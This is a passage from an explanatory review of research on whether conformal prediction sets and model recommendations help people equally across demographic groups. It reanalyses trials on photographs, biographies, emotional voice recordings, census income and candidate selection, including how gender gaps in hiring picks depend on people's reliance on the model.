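| Perceived age | Average-k sets | Pooled calibration | Group calibration |
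|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| 25 to 65 | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Over 65 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| **maxROR** | **1.11** | **1.26** | **1.51** |

With group calibration, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. For someone who is right 70% of the time without help, accuracy would rise to about 76% on photographs of younger people and fall to about 68% on photographs of older people. In the raw data, the difference between the most and least improved age groups was 1.77 percentage points with average-k sets, 3.23 with pooled calibration and 6.25 with group calibration.

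Liu and colleagues later rebuilt prediction sets for the same test photographs with slightly different settings, and published the results for each age group. Their figures show how much the lists changed:

| Rebuilt sets | Coverage | Average size | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, pooled | 95.3% | 2.17 | 50.4% |
| Under 25, group | 92.0% | 1.62 | 67.4% |
| Over 65, pooled | 84.6% | 2.91 | 18.7% |
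| Over 65, group | 89.0% | 4.31 | 0% |

Under group calibration, two-thirds of the sets for younger people contained a single occupation, but none of the sets for older people did. A participant who saw a photograph of an older person for one second would have had to choose from a list of about four occupations.

People working alone did better and worse on the same age groups as the model, although their accuracy varied less between groups. They already judged photographs of younger people more accurately than those of older people, so the larger gains for younger people widened the outcome gap between the two groups.

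### Biographies

The biographies came from BiosBias, a collection of short public biographies. Its creators had extracted each person's occupation from the text and inferred their gender from pronouns such as "she" and "his". Participants read up to 400 characters and chose from ten occupations, including professor, dentist, photographer and model. The AI model was a simple classifier that used text representations from BERT, an older language model. It classified 78.9% of the biographies correctly, and its accuracy differed by only 2.7 percentage points between women and men. In the sets that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, women had higher coverage than men under pooled calibration and shorter sets under group calibration, which suggests that women were the easy group.

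| Biographies of | Average-k sets | Pooled calibration | Group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
| **maxROR** | **1.34** | **1.12** | **1.33** |

All three kinds of set clearly helped with both groups, but average-k and group-calibrated sets helped more with women's biographies, while pooled sets helped more with men's. The maxROR figures don't show this reversal, because maxROR always divides the larger odds ratio by the smaller.

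The evidence that group calibration widened the gain gap is also less clear for the biographies than for the photographs. The maxROR rose from 1.12 with pooled calibration to 1.33 with group calibration, but the raw gain gap was about 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points for all three kinds of set. The two measures can differ partly because the regression adjusts for the difficulty of each biography.

Average-k sets had almost the same effects as group-calibrated sets, although the sets were quite different. With average-k, the average size of women's and men's sets differed by only 0.01 labels, so shorter sets for women cannot explain why women's biographies gained so much more than men's.

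### Voices

For the third task, participants listened to recordings from RAVDESS, in which 12 female and 12 male professional actors speak the same two short sentences in different emotional tones. The words therefore gave no clue to the emotion. Each clip lasted about four seconds, and participants could replay it before choosing from eight emotions, such as calm, fearful and surprised. The model was a speech system that its developers had fine-tuned to recognize emotion. It was 71.1% accurate, with a gap of 7.8 points between women and men. The rebuilt sets again suggest that women were the easy group.

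| Voices of | Average-k sets | Pooled calibration | Group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |
| **maxROR** | **1.02** | **1.01** | **1.28** |

With pooled calibration, the gain gap was almost zero. The model was noticeably less accurate for one group, and coverage differed by 3.9 percentage points, yet people's odds of a correct answer rose by about a third for both groups. Cresswell and colleagues point out that the sets were nearly the same length for women and men.

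A set's length depends on how confident the model is, so sets can be equally long without being equally reliable. A model that is about as confident about men's voices as about women's will produce sets of similar length for both, even if it is wrong more often about men's. The sets for men are then just as easy to use but leave out the right emotion more often.

Participants may also have compensated for some of the missing answers. According to trial figures that Liu and colleagues published, under pooled calibration people chose an emotion from the list for 90.7% of women's recordings and 88.0% of men's. They chose an emotion outside the list slightly more often for men, whose lists were less reliable.

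Group calibration reduced the coverage difference to 0.6 points but made the sets much less equal in length. The odds ratio for women's voices rose from 1.34 to 1.43, while the ratio for men's voices fell from 1.36 to 1.12, which is no longer clearly different from no effect. The sets for men's voices helped people less, even though they now contained the right emotion more often.

### What the gain gap depended on

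The model's accuracy gap predicted the gain gap poorly. With pooled calibration, the voices task had a 7.8-point accuracy gap but almost no gain gap, while the biographies task had an accuracy gap of only 2.7 points and a maxROR of 1.12. With group calibration, all three tasks had a maxROR of at least 1.28, although their accuracy gaps ranged from 2.7 to 22.2 points.

To find a better predictor of unequal improvement, Cresswell and colleagues compared the most and least improved groups in each of the nine combinations of task and set type. The gap in improvement tended to be larger when the groups differed more in average set size or in how often they received single-item sets. It showed no apparent relationship with the difference in coverage.

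The gap in gains between groups also did not follow the difference in reliance, measured roughly as the share of answers that participants chose from the list. The combination with the most equal gains had the largest difference in reliance. This makes it less likely that the gaps in gains arose simply because people trusted the lists more for some groups.

Set size can matter more than coverage because calibration changes the length of many lists to add the right answer to a few. In the rebuilt sets for men's biographies, group calibration raised coverage from 88.2% to 90.1% and cut the share of lists with only one occupation from 60.1% to 29.0%. About two more lists in every hundred contained the right occupation, but at least 31 in every hundred went from one occupation to two or more, so the reader had to choose between them.

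This explanation is plausible, but the trial gives it less support than the reported correlation suggests. Here are the largest differences in average set size between any two groups, next to the maxROR:

| Task | Kind of set | Largest size difference (labels) | maxROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Average-k | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Pooled | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Group | 3.16 | 1.51 |
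| Biographies | Average-k | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Group | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Average-k | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Voices | Pooled | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Group | 0.71 | 1.28 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. Excluding group calibration on the photographs, it drops to 0.19. The average-k sets fit the pattern badly. In the biographies task they had the most equal sizes and the largest maxROR. In the photographs task their sizes were less equal than those of the pooled sets, but their gains were more equal. Cresswell and colleagues found a stronger relationship partly because they compared only the most and least improved groups, which are not always the groups with the longest and shortest sets.

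The trial also could not fully separate the effects of set size and coverage, because group calibration changes both. It did not record how participants used the lists. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. One participant might pick the most plausible answer from the list, while another might decide first and use the list as a check. Long lists would probably hinder the first participant more than the second.

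Based on these results, Cresswell and colleagues recommended that developers aim for equal set sizes, or equal shares of singletons, instead of equal coverage.

### Did the easy group gain more?

Cresswell and colleagues concluded that prediction sets can widen gaps by helping easy groups much more than hard ones. The maxROR cannot test this because it does not show which group gained more. The easy group's odds ratio divided by the hard group's does show this. It is above 1 when the easy group gained more and below 1 when the hard group did.

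| Task | Easy and hard group | Average-k sets | Pooled calibration | Group calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Under 25, over 65 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Women, men | 1.34 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Women, men | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.28 |

With group calibration, the easy group gained more in all three tasks. With pooled calibration, it gained more in the photographs, about the same in the voices, and less in the biographies. With average-k sets, the groups' gains differed substantially only in the biographies. The trial therefore supports only the narrower claim that help favours the easy group when developers equalize coverage.

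Even in the photographs, the gains did not closely follow the model's accuracy. With average-k sets, the gain for older people was nearly as large as the gain for younger people, although the model was least accurate on older people. People of unknown age gained the least or tied for the least with every kind of set.

It is also unclear whether the easy group's larger gains widened the outcome gap in the other two tasks. That depends on which group's biographies and voices people judged better without help, and the published results tables do not include those baselines.

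### How much could be chance

The figure of 0.91 for older people is the trial's most worrying result, because it suggests that an aid designed to treat groups equally worsened decisions about one group. It is also among the least certain, because only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs show people who look over 65. At that rate, the 50 participants in each condition gave about 160 responses to photographs of older people, compared with about 1,300 for the middle-aged group.

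If people were right about 70% of the time and their responses were independent, an odds ratio of 0.91 based on so few responses would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.5. That range includes real harm, no effect, and a benefit as large as the one for younger people.

The ten fixed batches add to the problem. Together they probably contained only about 30 different photographs of older people, and several participants in every condition judged each one. A few unusually misleading lists could have lowered the result for the whole group. Recruiting more participants to judge the same photographs would not have fixed this.

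The maxROR can also show a gain gap where none exists. It divides the largest odds ratio by the smallest, so it can never be below 1. Even if an aid helped every group equally, random variation would make some groups' odds ratios higher than others', which would push the maxROR above 1. The more groups there are, the further apart the highest and lowest odds ratios are likely to be by chance, especially if one of the groups is small.

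The same assumptions give a rough estimate of this effect. If the aid helped all groups equally, the maxROR would typically be about 1.1 for the biographies and the voices, which have two groups each, and nearly 1.4 for the photographs, which have four age groups. By this standard, the 1.26 for pooled calibration on the photographs is no evidence of a gain gap, and the 1.51 for group calibration is only weak evidence. The 1.12 for pooled calibration on the biographies is also about what chance would produce.

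Liu and colleagues saw a similar inflation when they repeated the photograph task with a language model in place of people. For pooled calibration, the maxROR was 1.09 in their full data but averaged 1.23 across 1,000 random resamples of the same data, which add further random variation.

Cresswell and colleagues present the maxROR as a descriptive statistic and give no confidence interval or significance test for it. They acknowledge that several of the odds ratios were not statistically significant, and that the photographs were the weakest case because they had four unequal groups. They respond that the three datasets are independent and show the same pattern. The maxROR was higher with group calibration than with pooled calibration in the photographs (1.51 against 1.26), the biographies (1.33 against 1.12) and the voices (1.28 against 1.01).

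That agreement is some evidence for the prediction, particularly because the researchers registered it in advance. But if group calibration made no difference, each task would still have an even chance of giving a result in the predicted direction, and all three would do so one time in eight.

The evidence that equalizing coverage shifted help towards the easy group is stronger when direction is taken into account. In the biographies, the ratio of the easy group's odds ratio to the hard group's rose from 0.90 with pooled calibration to 1.33 with group calibration. On the same rough assumptions, that is a change of about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. In the voices, the ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.28, which is about two standard errors. In the photographs, it rose from 1.24 to 1.51, which is less than one. These counts of standard errors are probably somewhat too high,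 because they ignore the repeated use of the same cases. The biographies and the voices therefore provide the best evidence of the shift, even though the photographs had the largest maxROR.

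## Equal coverage or equal set size: the tests that followed

After their trial with 600 people, Cresswell and colleagues advised developers to equalize the size of prediction sets across groups rather than their coverage. Two studies from 2026 tested that advice. Liu and colleagues tried more kinds of prediction set, using language models in place of people, and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined what a group-wide average can hide.

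### Language models as participants

The earlier human trials had cost about £1,500 in payments for 30,000 to 42,500 responses, while Liu and colleagues paid 82 cents for 60,000 responses from one language model. They reused the photographs, biographies and voice recordings from the human trial. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the photographs, GPT-4o-mini the biographies and GPT-4o-audio-preview the recordings. Each model answered every case five or eight times without a prediction set, and the same number of times with each kind of set.

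The table compares the gain gaps for people and language models. It gives the maxROR minus 1 as a percentage, so 26% corresponds to the 1.26 reported earlier for people.

| Task | People, pooled | People, group | Language model, pooled | Language model, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (FACET) | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Biographies (BiosBias) | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Voices (RAVDESS) | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

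In all three tasks, group calibration gave a larger gain gap than pooled calibration, for both language models and people. Under group calibration, the language model's gap was nearly three times the human gap for the voices, but a quarter of it for the biographies.

The biographies barely support even the shared order. When Liu and colleagues used the same regression as the human trial, the order reversed, with 27.4% for pooled calibration and 9.9% for group calibration. They give this mismatch as a reason for adding a term for how often the model chose an answer from the list, so the adjusted analysis only weakly confirms the trial's result. The added term probably did not create the order, because the accuracies they publish for women and men give about 7% for pooled calibration and 9% for group calibration without any adjustment. But a difference that small means little, and the gain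 gap was about 1 percentage point under both methods.

Another language model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave 50% and 66% on the biographies. The order was the same, but the gaps were seven to eight times as large as GPT-4o-mini's. Llama was less accurate without help (67.5% against 79.0%), so it made more errors that the lists could correct.

### What the models can stand in for

The voice task shows the limits of the substitution most clearly. Without a list, GPT-4o-audio-preview identified 21% of the emotions, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing among eight. With pooled sets it reached 44%, but picking at random from those lists would have been right about half the time, by a rough estimate from their length and coverage. Whenever the model chose an emotion outside the list, it was wrong. Its 79% gain gap therefore mostly reflects how the lists for women and men differed, and is little evidence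 of how a competent listener would combine a list with what they hear.

Unlike the human participants, the models also had no one-second limit on viewing the photographs and got no feedback on their answers. Eight answers from one model vary less than answers from eight people would. Both studies drew their cases from the same test data, so a few odd photographs could distort both in the same way.

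Language models can reasonably stand in for a reader who nearly always picks from the list. In most of the comparisons Liu and colleagues publish, the models picked from the list more often than people did. In early experiments, more capable models did so even more consistently, so current models might imitate people less well than the small, older ones used here. Liu and colleagues present the method as a cheap first pass for choosing which kinds of set to test on people, and the evidence supports that use.

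### Two other ways to build the sets

*Label clustering* gives separate thresholds to groups of answers instead of groups of people. A model may recognize tennis players easily but often confuse labourers with craftsmen, and a single threshold ignores that difference. Liu and colleagues used 30% of the calibration cases to see how the scores were distributed for each answer. An algorithm clustered answers with similar distributions, and the researchers used the remaining cases to set a threshold for each cluster. The same thresholds apply to everyone, so developers do not need to know anyone's age, gender or race.

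*Backward conformal prediction* lets the developer set a maximum list size, then calculates for each case the error rate that goes with a list no longer than that. The error rate varies from case to case, so the guarantee applies only to its average. Liu and colleagues began with a limit based on the average size of the pooled sets and raised it until coverage reached 90%. The lists were almost equally long for every group, but none had just one answer.

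They also added a fourth task, placing people from US census data into one of ten income brackets, with five racial categories as the groups. The model that produced the sets was right 31% of the time, and the language model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 14.7% of the time without the sets.

Each cell below gives the maxROR minus 1, followed by the language model's overall gain in percentage points.

| Task | Pooled | Group | Label clusters | Backward |
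|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.0%; +2.9 | 37.7%; +3.0 | 13.5%; +4.8 | 8.5%; +1.5 |
| Biographies | 6.9%; +1.8 | 8.1%; +2.0 | 1.6%; +0.8 | 0.3%; +0.5 |
| Voices | 10.5%; +23.2 | 79.2%; +23.5 | 12.1%; +25.1 | 17.0%; +18.1 |
| Income | 19.4%; +5.7 | 17.5%; +0.2 | 7.2%; +4.0 | 19.7%; +0.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that label clustering offers the best balance between equal gains and useful lists. The size of the gains matters as well as the gap between groups, because an aid that helps nobody also has no gap. Backward prediction had the smallest gap on the biographies, at 0.3%, but it raised accuracy by only about half a point for both women and men. On the income task, group calibration produced lists of about seven of the ten brackets, which were almost no help to anyone, yet its gap in gains was slightly smaller than that of pooled calibration.

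Another weakness of the income results is that the published prompts state the person's race when they give the language model a list, but not when it works alone. Differences in gain between racial groups could come partly from this extra information.

The photographs show again why the maxROR needs a direction. By that measure, label clustering did worse than pooled calibration (13.5% against 9.0%). The language model's accuracy on the youngest and oldest people suggests the opposite:

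| Photographs of people | No list | Pooled | Group | Label clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Over 65 | 65.3% | 69.5% | 65.4% | 72.9% |
| **Difference (points)** | **18.0** | **16.3** | **21.7** | **14.5** |

The model was more accurate on both groups with label clustering than with any other method in the table, and its accuracy improved more for older people. The maxROR counts that larger gain as a disparity even though it narrowed the gap between the groups. Group calibration gave older people's lists higher coverage than pooled calibration did, but accuracy on their photographs was 4 points lower. Very few photographs show people over 65, so a different sample could change the ranking of the methods.

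Another comparison gives a sense of how much chance affects these figures. Liu and colleagues also tried clustering demographic groups. The voice task had two genders and two clusters, so each gender had its own threshold, as in group calibration. This version differed mainly in having fewer recordings left for calibration and slightly different settings. Its maxROR was 110%, against 79% for ordinary group calibration.

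### Where differences in set size come from

Liu and colleagues prove that the difference in average set size between two groups can never exceed the sum of three parts:

1. **Variation within clusters.** Some answers in a cluster lead to longer lists than others. If one group has more cases with those answers, its average is higher.
2. **Variation between clusters.** Whole clusters can have longer lists than others, and one group may have more cases in them.
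3. **Variation between groups for the same answer.** For example, recordings of men who sound fearful may get longer lists than recordings of women who sound fearful.

Pooled calibration is equivalent to using one cluster. The second part is then zero, but the first can be large because easy and hard answers share a threshold. Giving every answer its own cluster makes the first part zero, but each threshold then depends on few cases. In the voice task, 588 recordings remained for calibration after the clustering step. Two equal clusters would have 294 recordings per threshold, and eight would have about 74. With so few cases, some clusters' lists can become much longer than others'. Group calibration tends to increase the third part because it gives women and men different thresholds.

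Two clusters gave the smallest difference in set size on both the biographies and the voices, averaged over ten random splits of the data. This is partly because two clusters let the method treat easy and hard answers differently while leaving plenty of cases for each threshold. But when Liu and colleagues measured the three parts in the voice task, the third was usually the largest, and it produced the dip at two clusters. The proof doesn't explain why this part should be smallest at two, so another dataset might need a different number.

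The smallest difference in set size also did not bring the most equal gains. In a test on one split of the biographies, two clusters gave the smallest size difference (0.024 labels) and a maxROR of 4.4%, while six clusters gave a larger size difference (0.034) and a maxROR of 0.5%. Across one to ten clusters, the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.09. The size differences were all tiny, however, so the test provides little evidence about the much larger ones that group calibration can create.

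### How closely gains followed set size

The main evidence for equal set size comes from comparing methods. For each task, Liu and colleagues plotted the maxROR of the five methods against the difference in set size and, separately, against the difference in coverage. In all four tasks, the maxROR tended to be higher where set sizes were less equal and lower where coverage was less equal. They conclude that developers should prioritize equal set size.

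The strength of the pattern varies by task. Their published figures give a correlation between size difference and maxROR of 0.93 for the photographs, 0.80 for the biographies and 0.97 for the voices, but only 0.03 for the income task. Each correlation is calculated from five points, and the high ones depend heavily on the methods that set thresholds by demographic group. The methods also differ in average list length, coverage and the share of singletons, so the comparison cannot show that equal sizes caused the equal gains. To test that, researchers would need to change the size difference between groups while keeping everything else the same.

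The evidence also comes largely from overlapping teams. Jesse Cresswell and Mouloud Belbahri co-authored the 600-person trial, the language-model study and the later work by Gao and colleagues. Several papers from overlapping teams are weaker evidence than the same number from separate groups, though the overlap does not make the results wrong. Cresswell and colleagues released their code and participants' responses, so other researchers can check the analysis. A trial by another team, with new participants and new cases, would be a stronger test.

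### What equal sizes cost the hard group

If the model is less accurate on one group, lists of equal length leave out the right answer more often for that group. Backward prediction, for example, produced lists that averaged 3.47 occupations for the youngest people in the photographs and 3.53 for the oldest, but the right occupation was missing from 5% of the youngest group's lists and 14% of the oldest group's. In the voice task, the right emotion was missing from 4% of the lists for women and 12% of those for men.

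Supporters of equal coverage regard that as the unfairness to prevent. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) adapts familiar fairness standards to prediction sets by applying them to whether a label is on the list instead of whether the model predicts it. In lending, equality of opportunity would mean that among people who would repay a loan, "will repay" appears on the list equally often for every group. This standard doesn't depend on the length of the list.

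Better calibration cannot remove the conflict entirely. Gao and colleagues prove that the average list length has a minimum, which rises as the answer becomes harder to predict from the available information. With ten possible answers, raising coverage from 90% to 91% increases this minimum by about 4.4%, and each further point increases it by more. A group whose cases are hard to predict therefore cannot have both very short lists and high coverage. Real methods may still have room to improve on both. In the photographs, the largest coverage difference was 10.7 points with pooled calibration and 7.5 with label clustering, and the largest size difference fell from 0.74 labels to 0.36.

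The harm from a missing answer depends on how people use the list. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. For that purpose, a missing diagnosis could be far worse than two unnecessary ones. But when someone uses the list to check a first guess, a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong guess and seem to confirm it.

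A very cautious doctor might choose the treatment with the least bad worst-case result across the listed diagnoses. Hullman and colleagues describe a proof that this is the best rule for someone who wants protection against the worst case and knows only the list and its coverage. Under that rule, longer lists for one group could lead to more tests and referrals for patients in that group, even if diagnoses were equally accurate for everyone.

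Their criticism also applies to the way both sides measure success. If a patient's symptoms point most strongly to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, a doctor who acts on that possibility makes a sensible decision. But if the patient turns out to have psoriasis, a study of accuracy would count the decision as an error. Such a study would also give a missed melanoma the same weight as a missed case of psoriasis. Two groups could therefore show equal gains in accuracy but suffer different amounts of harm.

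Prediction sets also leave out how likely each option is. A list of "eczema, psoriasis" looks the same whether the model assigns eczema three times the probability of psoriasis or the same probability. Someone with no information beyond the model's would do better with accurate probabilities. Doctors often have more information, for example from examining the patient, and even accurate probabilities can mislead them if they trust the model over their own evidence.

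Hullman and colleagues lean towards prioritising set size over coverage. They suggest that coverage may matter less to users than researchers assume, and that developers could first decide how useful a list must be and then seek the highest coverage that meets that requirement. But they warn against using any single experiment to choose a coverage level or method for people in general.

### When a group's average points the wrong way

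Equal coverage and equal set size are both averages over everyone in a group, so they depend on which cases the group contains. Here is an illustration with two occupations, one easy for the model to recognize and one hard:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average set size, easy occupation | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Average set size, hard occupation | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Share of the group in the easy occupation | 80% | 20% |
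| **Average set size, whole group** | **1.84** | **2.66** |

Women get longer lists than men in both occupations, but their overall average is shorter because most of them work in the easy one. The averages are 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 1.84 for women and 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.66 for men. A developer who tried to equalize the averages might lengthen women's lists or shorten men's, which would widen the difference within each occupation. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

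Gao and colleagues give a formula that splits the overall difference into two parts. Here, the average difference within occupations is 0.2 labels more for women, and the difference due to the mix of occupations is 1.02 labels fewer. The total is 0.82 fewer labels for women.

To see how often this happens in real data, they compared groups again after reweighting people so that both groups had a similar mix of easy and hard predictions. If 80 women and 20 men have similar predictions from the model, each woman counts as 0.2 of a person and each man as 0.8, so both groups contribute 16. Reweighting doesn't change the lists. In a set of biographies, they counted the occupations in which the difference between women and men was in the opposite direction to the overall difference, at 17 levels of coverage. There were 20 such reversals before reweighting and 2 after. In five years of US census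 data, with levels of education in place of occupations, reversals fell from 930 to 614, and strong reversals fell from 400 to 1.

Averages can also hide differences in coverage. In a demonstration with 28 occupations, Gao and colleagues used group calibration to give women and men 90% coverage each. Among people whose occupation was "model", the lists contained the right answer for 89.8% of women but only 41.1% of men.

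The same caution applies to the differences in gain between groups in the human trial. The women and men in the biographies worked in different mixes of occupations, so their gains may differ partly because the lists helped more with some occupations than others. The regression adjusted for the difficulty of each case but did not compare women and men within the same occupation.

### Adjusting coverage inside each group

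Developers could set a separate threshold for every combination of gender and occupation, but many combinations would have too few cases. Gao and colleagues propose Tilted Mondrian, which keeps one threshold per gender and adjusts the scores instead. On a separate batch of cases, it identifies which gender has lower coverage in each occupation. It then lowers that gender's scores for the occupation, which makes the label easier to include, and raises the other gender's. The method allows an adjustment only if no better-covered combination loses more than 1 point of coverage, no worse-covered one loses any, and no gap grows. The developer then keeps the adjustment fixed and sets the two thresholds on fresh cases, so the coverage guarantee for each gender still holds.

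These are the largest coverage gaps within any subgroup on new test cases, using the simplest score:

| Task | Groups compared | Subgroups | Before (points) | After (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from biographies | Women and men | Occupation | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| Occupation from census data | Women and men | Education | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Income from census data | White and Black people | Education | 3.3 | 2.4 |
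| Activity from time-use diaries | Women and men | Employment status | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The average list length hardly changed. The small increase for the diaries could occur because the method checks its limits only on the cases used to choose the adjustment. With another type of score, the diary gap grew from 0.7 to 3.6 points. A version that targets set size reduced the largest size difference in the census occupation task from 0.18 to 0.14 labels but made almost no difference for the biographies.

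Any such method can achieve more for a rare subgroup than for a common one. If men's overall coverage must stay the same, raising it in one occupation means lowering it in others. Suppose 2% of men are in an occupation where men have lower coverage than women, and 40% are in occupations where men have higher coverage. Lowering coverage by 1 point for the 40% allows a rise of up to 20 points for the 2%. Coverage for women in the first occupation can also fall by 1 point, so the gap there can shrink by at most 21 points. If 20% of men were in that occupation instead of 2%, the gap could shrink by at most 3 points.

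Gao and colleagues measured only the lists, so their results do not show whether using the lists leads people to make better or more equal decisions. Tilted Mondrian also requires data on each person's group, both to adjust the scores and to choose the threshold. Liu and colleagues had advised developers to avoid methods that use such data, because separate thresholds for demographic groups tended to make set sizes less equal.

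## Selecting job candidates with a model's recommendations

In the trials of prediction sets, people judged one case at a time and could give any answer. Recruiters are usually more constrained, because they compare several candidates and can interview only a few. Peng and colleagues tested how a model's recommendations affect this kind of choice. Their paper appeared in 2022, but they collected the data in August and September 2019, and the two models they trained are simple by current standards. The experiment is still useful because people's decisions differed a great deal depending on which model they used, even though the two models were similarly accurate overall.

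### Four candidates out of eight

Participants read eight short biographies and picked the four people who worked in a stated occupation, such as surgeon. The other four worked in an occupation that the models often confused with it, such as physician. There were six tasks, one for each occupation in three pairs (surgeons and physicians, attorneys and paralegals, professors and teachers), and each task had 200 sets of eight biographies. Every set contained two women and two men from each occupation. The researchers removed the sentence that named the person's job and tried to hide names, but left in pronouns such as "she" and "his".

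Some participants worked alone, and the others saw four recommendations from a word-count model, a neural network or a random draw. The word-count model gives each word a weight for or against an occupation and adds up the weights of the words in a biography. The neural network can learn less direct relationships between the words and the occupation. Both models were trained on about 259,000 biographies, and each recommended the four people with its highest confidence scores. The screen looked the same for all three sources, and participants knew they could ignore the recommendations.

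The experiment collected one judgment on each of 9,600 biographies in each of the four conditions, for a total of 38,400. The participants were online workers in the United States, not professional recruiters.

The main measure was the *true positive rate*, the share of qualified candidates who were among the four picks. Someone who guesses will find half of them on average. The *gender gap* is the rate for women minus the rate for men, so a negative gap means that participants found a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women.

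### Surgeons and paralegals

Peng and colleagues published the figures in the two right-hand columns below. The separate rates for women and men can be calculated from these figures because each set contained equal numbers of female and male surgeons. An asterisk marks a gap that was significant at the 1% level.

| Picking surgeons | Women found | Men found | All found | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
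| People alone | 58% | 64% | 61% | −6 |
| Neural model alone | 85.5% | 92.5% | 89% | −7* |
| People with neural model | 66.5% | 69.5% | 68% | −3 |
| Word-count model alone | 74% | 90% | 82% | −16* |
| People with word-count model | 66% | 82% | 74% | −16* |

People found more surgeons with either model, but the share they found rose by 13 points with the word-count model and only 7 with the neural model, even though the word-count model was less accurate. The share of women surgeons they found rose by about 8 points with either model. For men, it rose by 5.5 points with the neural model and 18 with the word-count model, so the word-count model's extra benefit went entirely to men.

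For paralegals, the gaps favour women:

| Picking paralegals | Women found | Men found | All found | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 64.5% | 55.5% | 60% | +9* |
| Neural model alone | 92.5% | 81.5% | 87% | +11* |
| People with neural model | 69.5% | 66.5% | 68% | +3 |
| Word-count model alone | 89.5% | 66.5% | 78% | +23* |
| People with word-count model | 77.5% | 62.5% | 70% | +15* |

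Both models were more accurate on men in the surgeon task and on women in the paralegal task. People working alone also found more of the candidates in these groups. With the word-count model, these groups gained more in both tasks and the gap widened. With the neural model, the other group gained more and the gap narrowed, which is possible under the gain formula even though the model was less accurate on that group.

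Each task included only 400 qualified women and 400 qualified men, so chance could have shifted these gaps noticeably. If the judgments were independent, the standard error was a little over 3 points for each gap in people's decisions and nearly 5 points for a difference between two gaps. By this estimate, the contrast between the two models is fairly solid, at 13 points for surgeons and 12 for paralegals, or between two and a half and three standard errors. The changes from people's unaided gaps are less certain. The surgeon gap widened from −6 to −16 with the word-count model, a change of about two standard errors, and the other three changes are each less than one and a half.

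People who saw random recommendations found 61% of surgeons, the same as people working alone, but they had a statistically significant gender gap of 13 points in favour of men. Random recommendations don't systematically favour men, so some of that shift was probably luck. On the teacher task, people working alone had a gap of 10 points in favour of women. It fell to 2 points with the neural model and 3 with random recommendations, so the neural model may have had little to do with the improvement.

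Peng and colleagues' published results show that the neural model had significant gaps for paralegals and surgeons, as shown above, and for physicians, where it found 9 points more of the women than of the men. This contradicts their statement that the model had no significant bias in any occupation. Peng and colleagues also write that an unbiased model reduced people's own bias. The people who used the neural model had no significant gap in any of the six occupations, so their decisions were more balanced than the model's picks for paralegals, surgeons and physicians.

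### Following wrong recommendations

Participants relied much more on the word-count model, including when it was wrong. The table shows how often their decisions matched incorrect recommendations about the biographies.

| Task | Random picks | Neural model | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Physician | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| Attorney | 62% | 66% | 74% |
| Paralegal | 63% | 63% | 72% |
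| Professor | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| Teacher | 61% | 62% | 80% |

In all six tasks, people followed the word-count model's mistakes significantly more often than random ones. For the neural model, this was true only in the surgeon task.

These matches include mistakes that people would have made anyway, but Peng and colleagues also published how often unaided people's decisions agreed with each model's, which allows a rough correction. For surgeons, people working alone made the same mistake in about 45% of the cases the neural model got wrong and 40% of those the word-count model got wrong. These starting levels were similar, but when people could see the recommendations, their agreement with the word-count model's mistakes rose much more than with the neural model's.

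The same figures give estimates of the two switching rates in the gain formula, on the assumption that people who already agreed with a model kept their answer:

| Task and model | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, neural | 27% | 35% |
| Surgeon, word-count | 64% | 68% |
| Paralegal, neural | 31% | 35% |
| Paralegal, word-count | 53% | 50% |

Participants were about as likely to adopt wrong advice as right advice from either model. They still gained accuracy, because both models were right far more often than the participants were. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to right advice more often than to wrong advice. The difference may be partly because participants in this study had to pick exactly four people, so anyone who accepted a recommended candidate had to drop another, even if they had no doubts about that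 person.

When people cannot tell good advice from bad, a model's gender gap carries over to their decisions in proportion to how much they rely on it. When selecting surgeons, people using the word-count model moved about 62% of the way from their unaided accuracy to the model's accuracy. If their gender gap had moved the same proportion of the way toward the model's gap, it would have been about −12 points, and the actual gap was −16. People using the neural model moved only 25% of the way, which predicts a gap of −6, and the actual gap was −3. For paralegals, the predicted gaps are +17 with the word-count model and +10 with the neural model, and the actual gaps were +15 and +3.

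All four results are within two standard errors of these predictions. Different amounts of reliance, plus chance, can explain them even if the neural model did not make people fairer. The neural model helped people less, and less of its gap appeared in their decisions. The professor task also fits this explanation. People relied heavily on the word-count model there, but its gap was only −6 points, and the gap in their decisions was −3 points.

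### Do people trust models they can understand?

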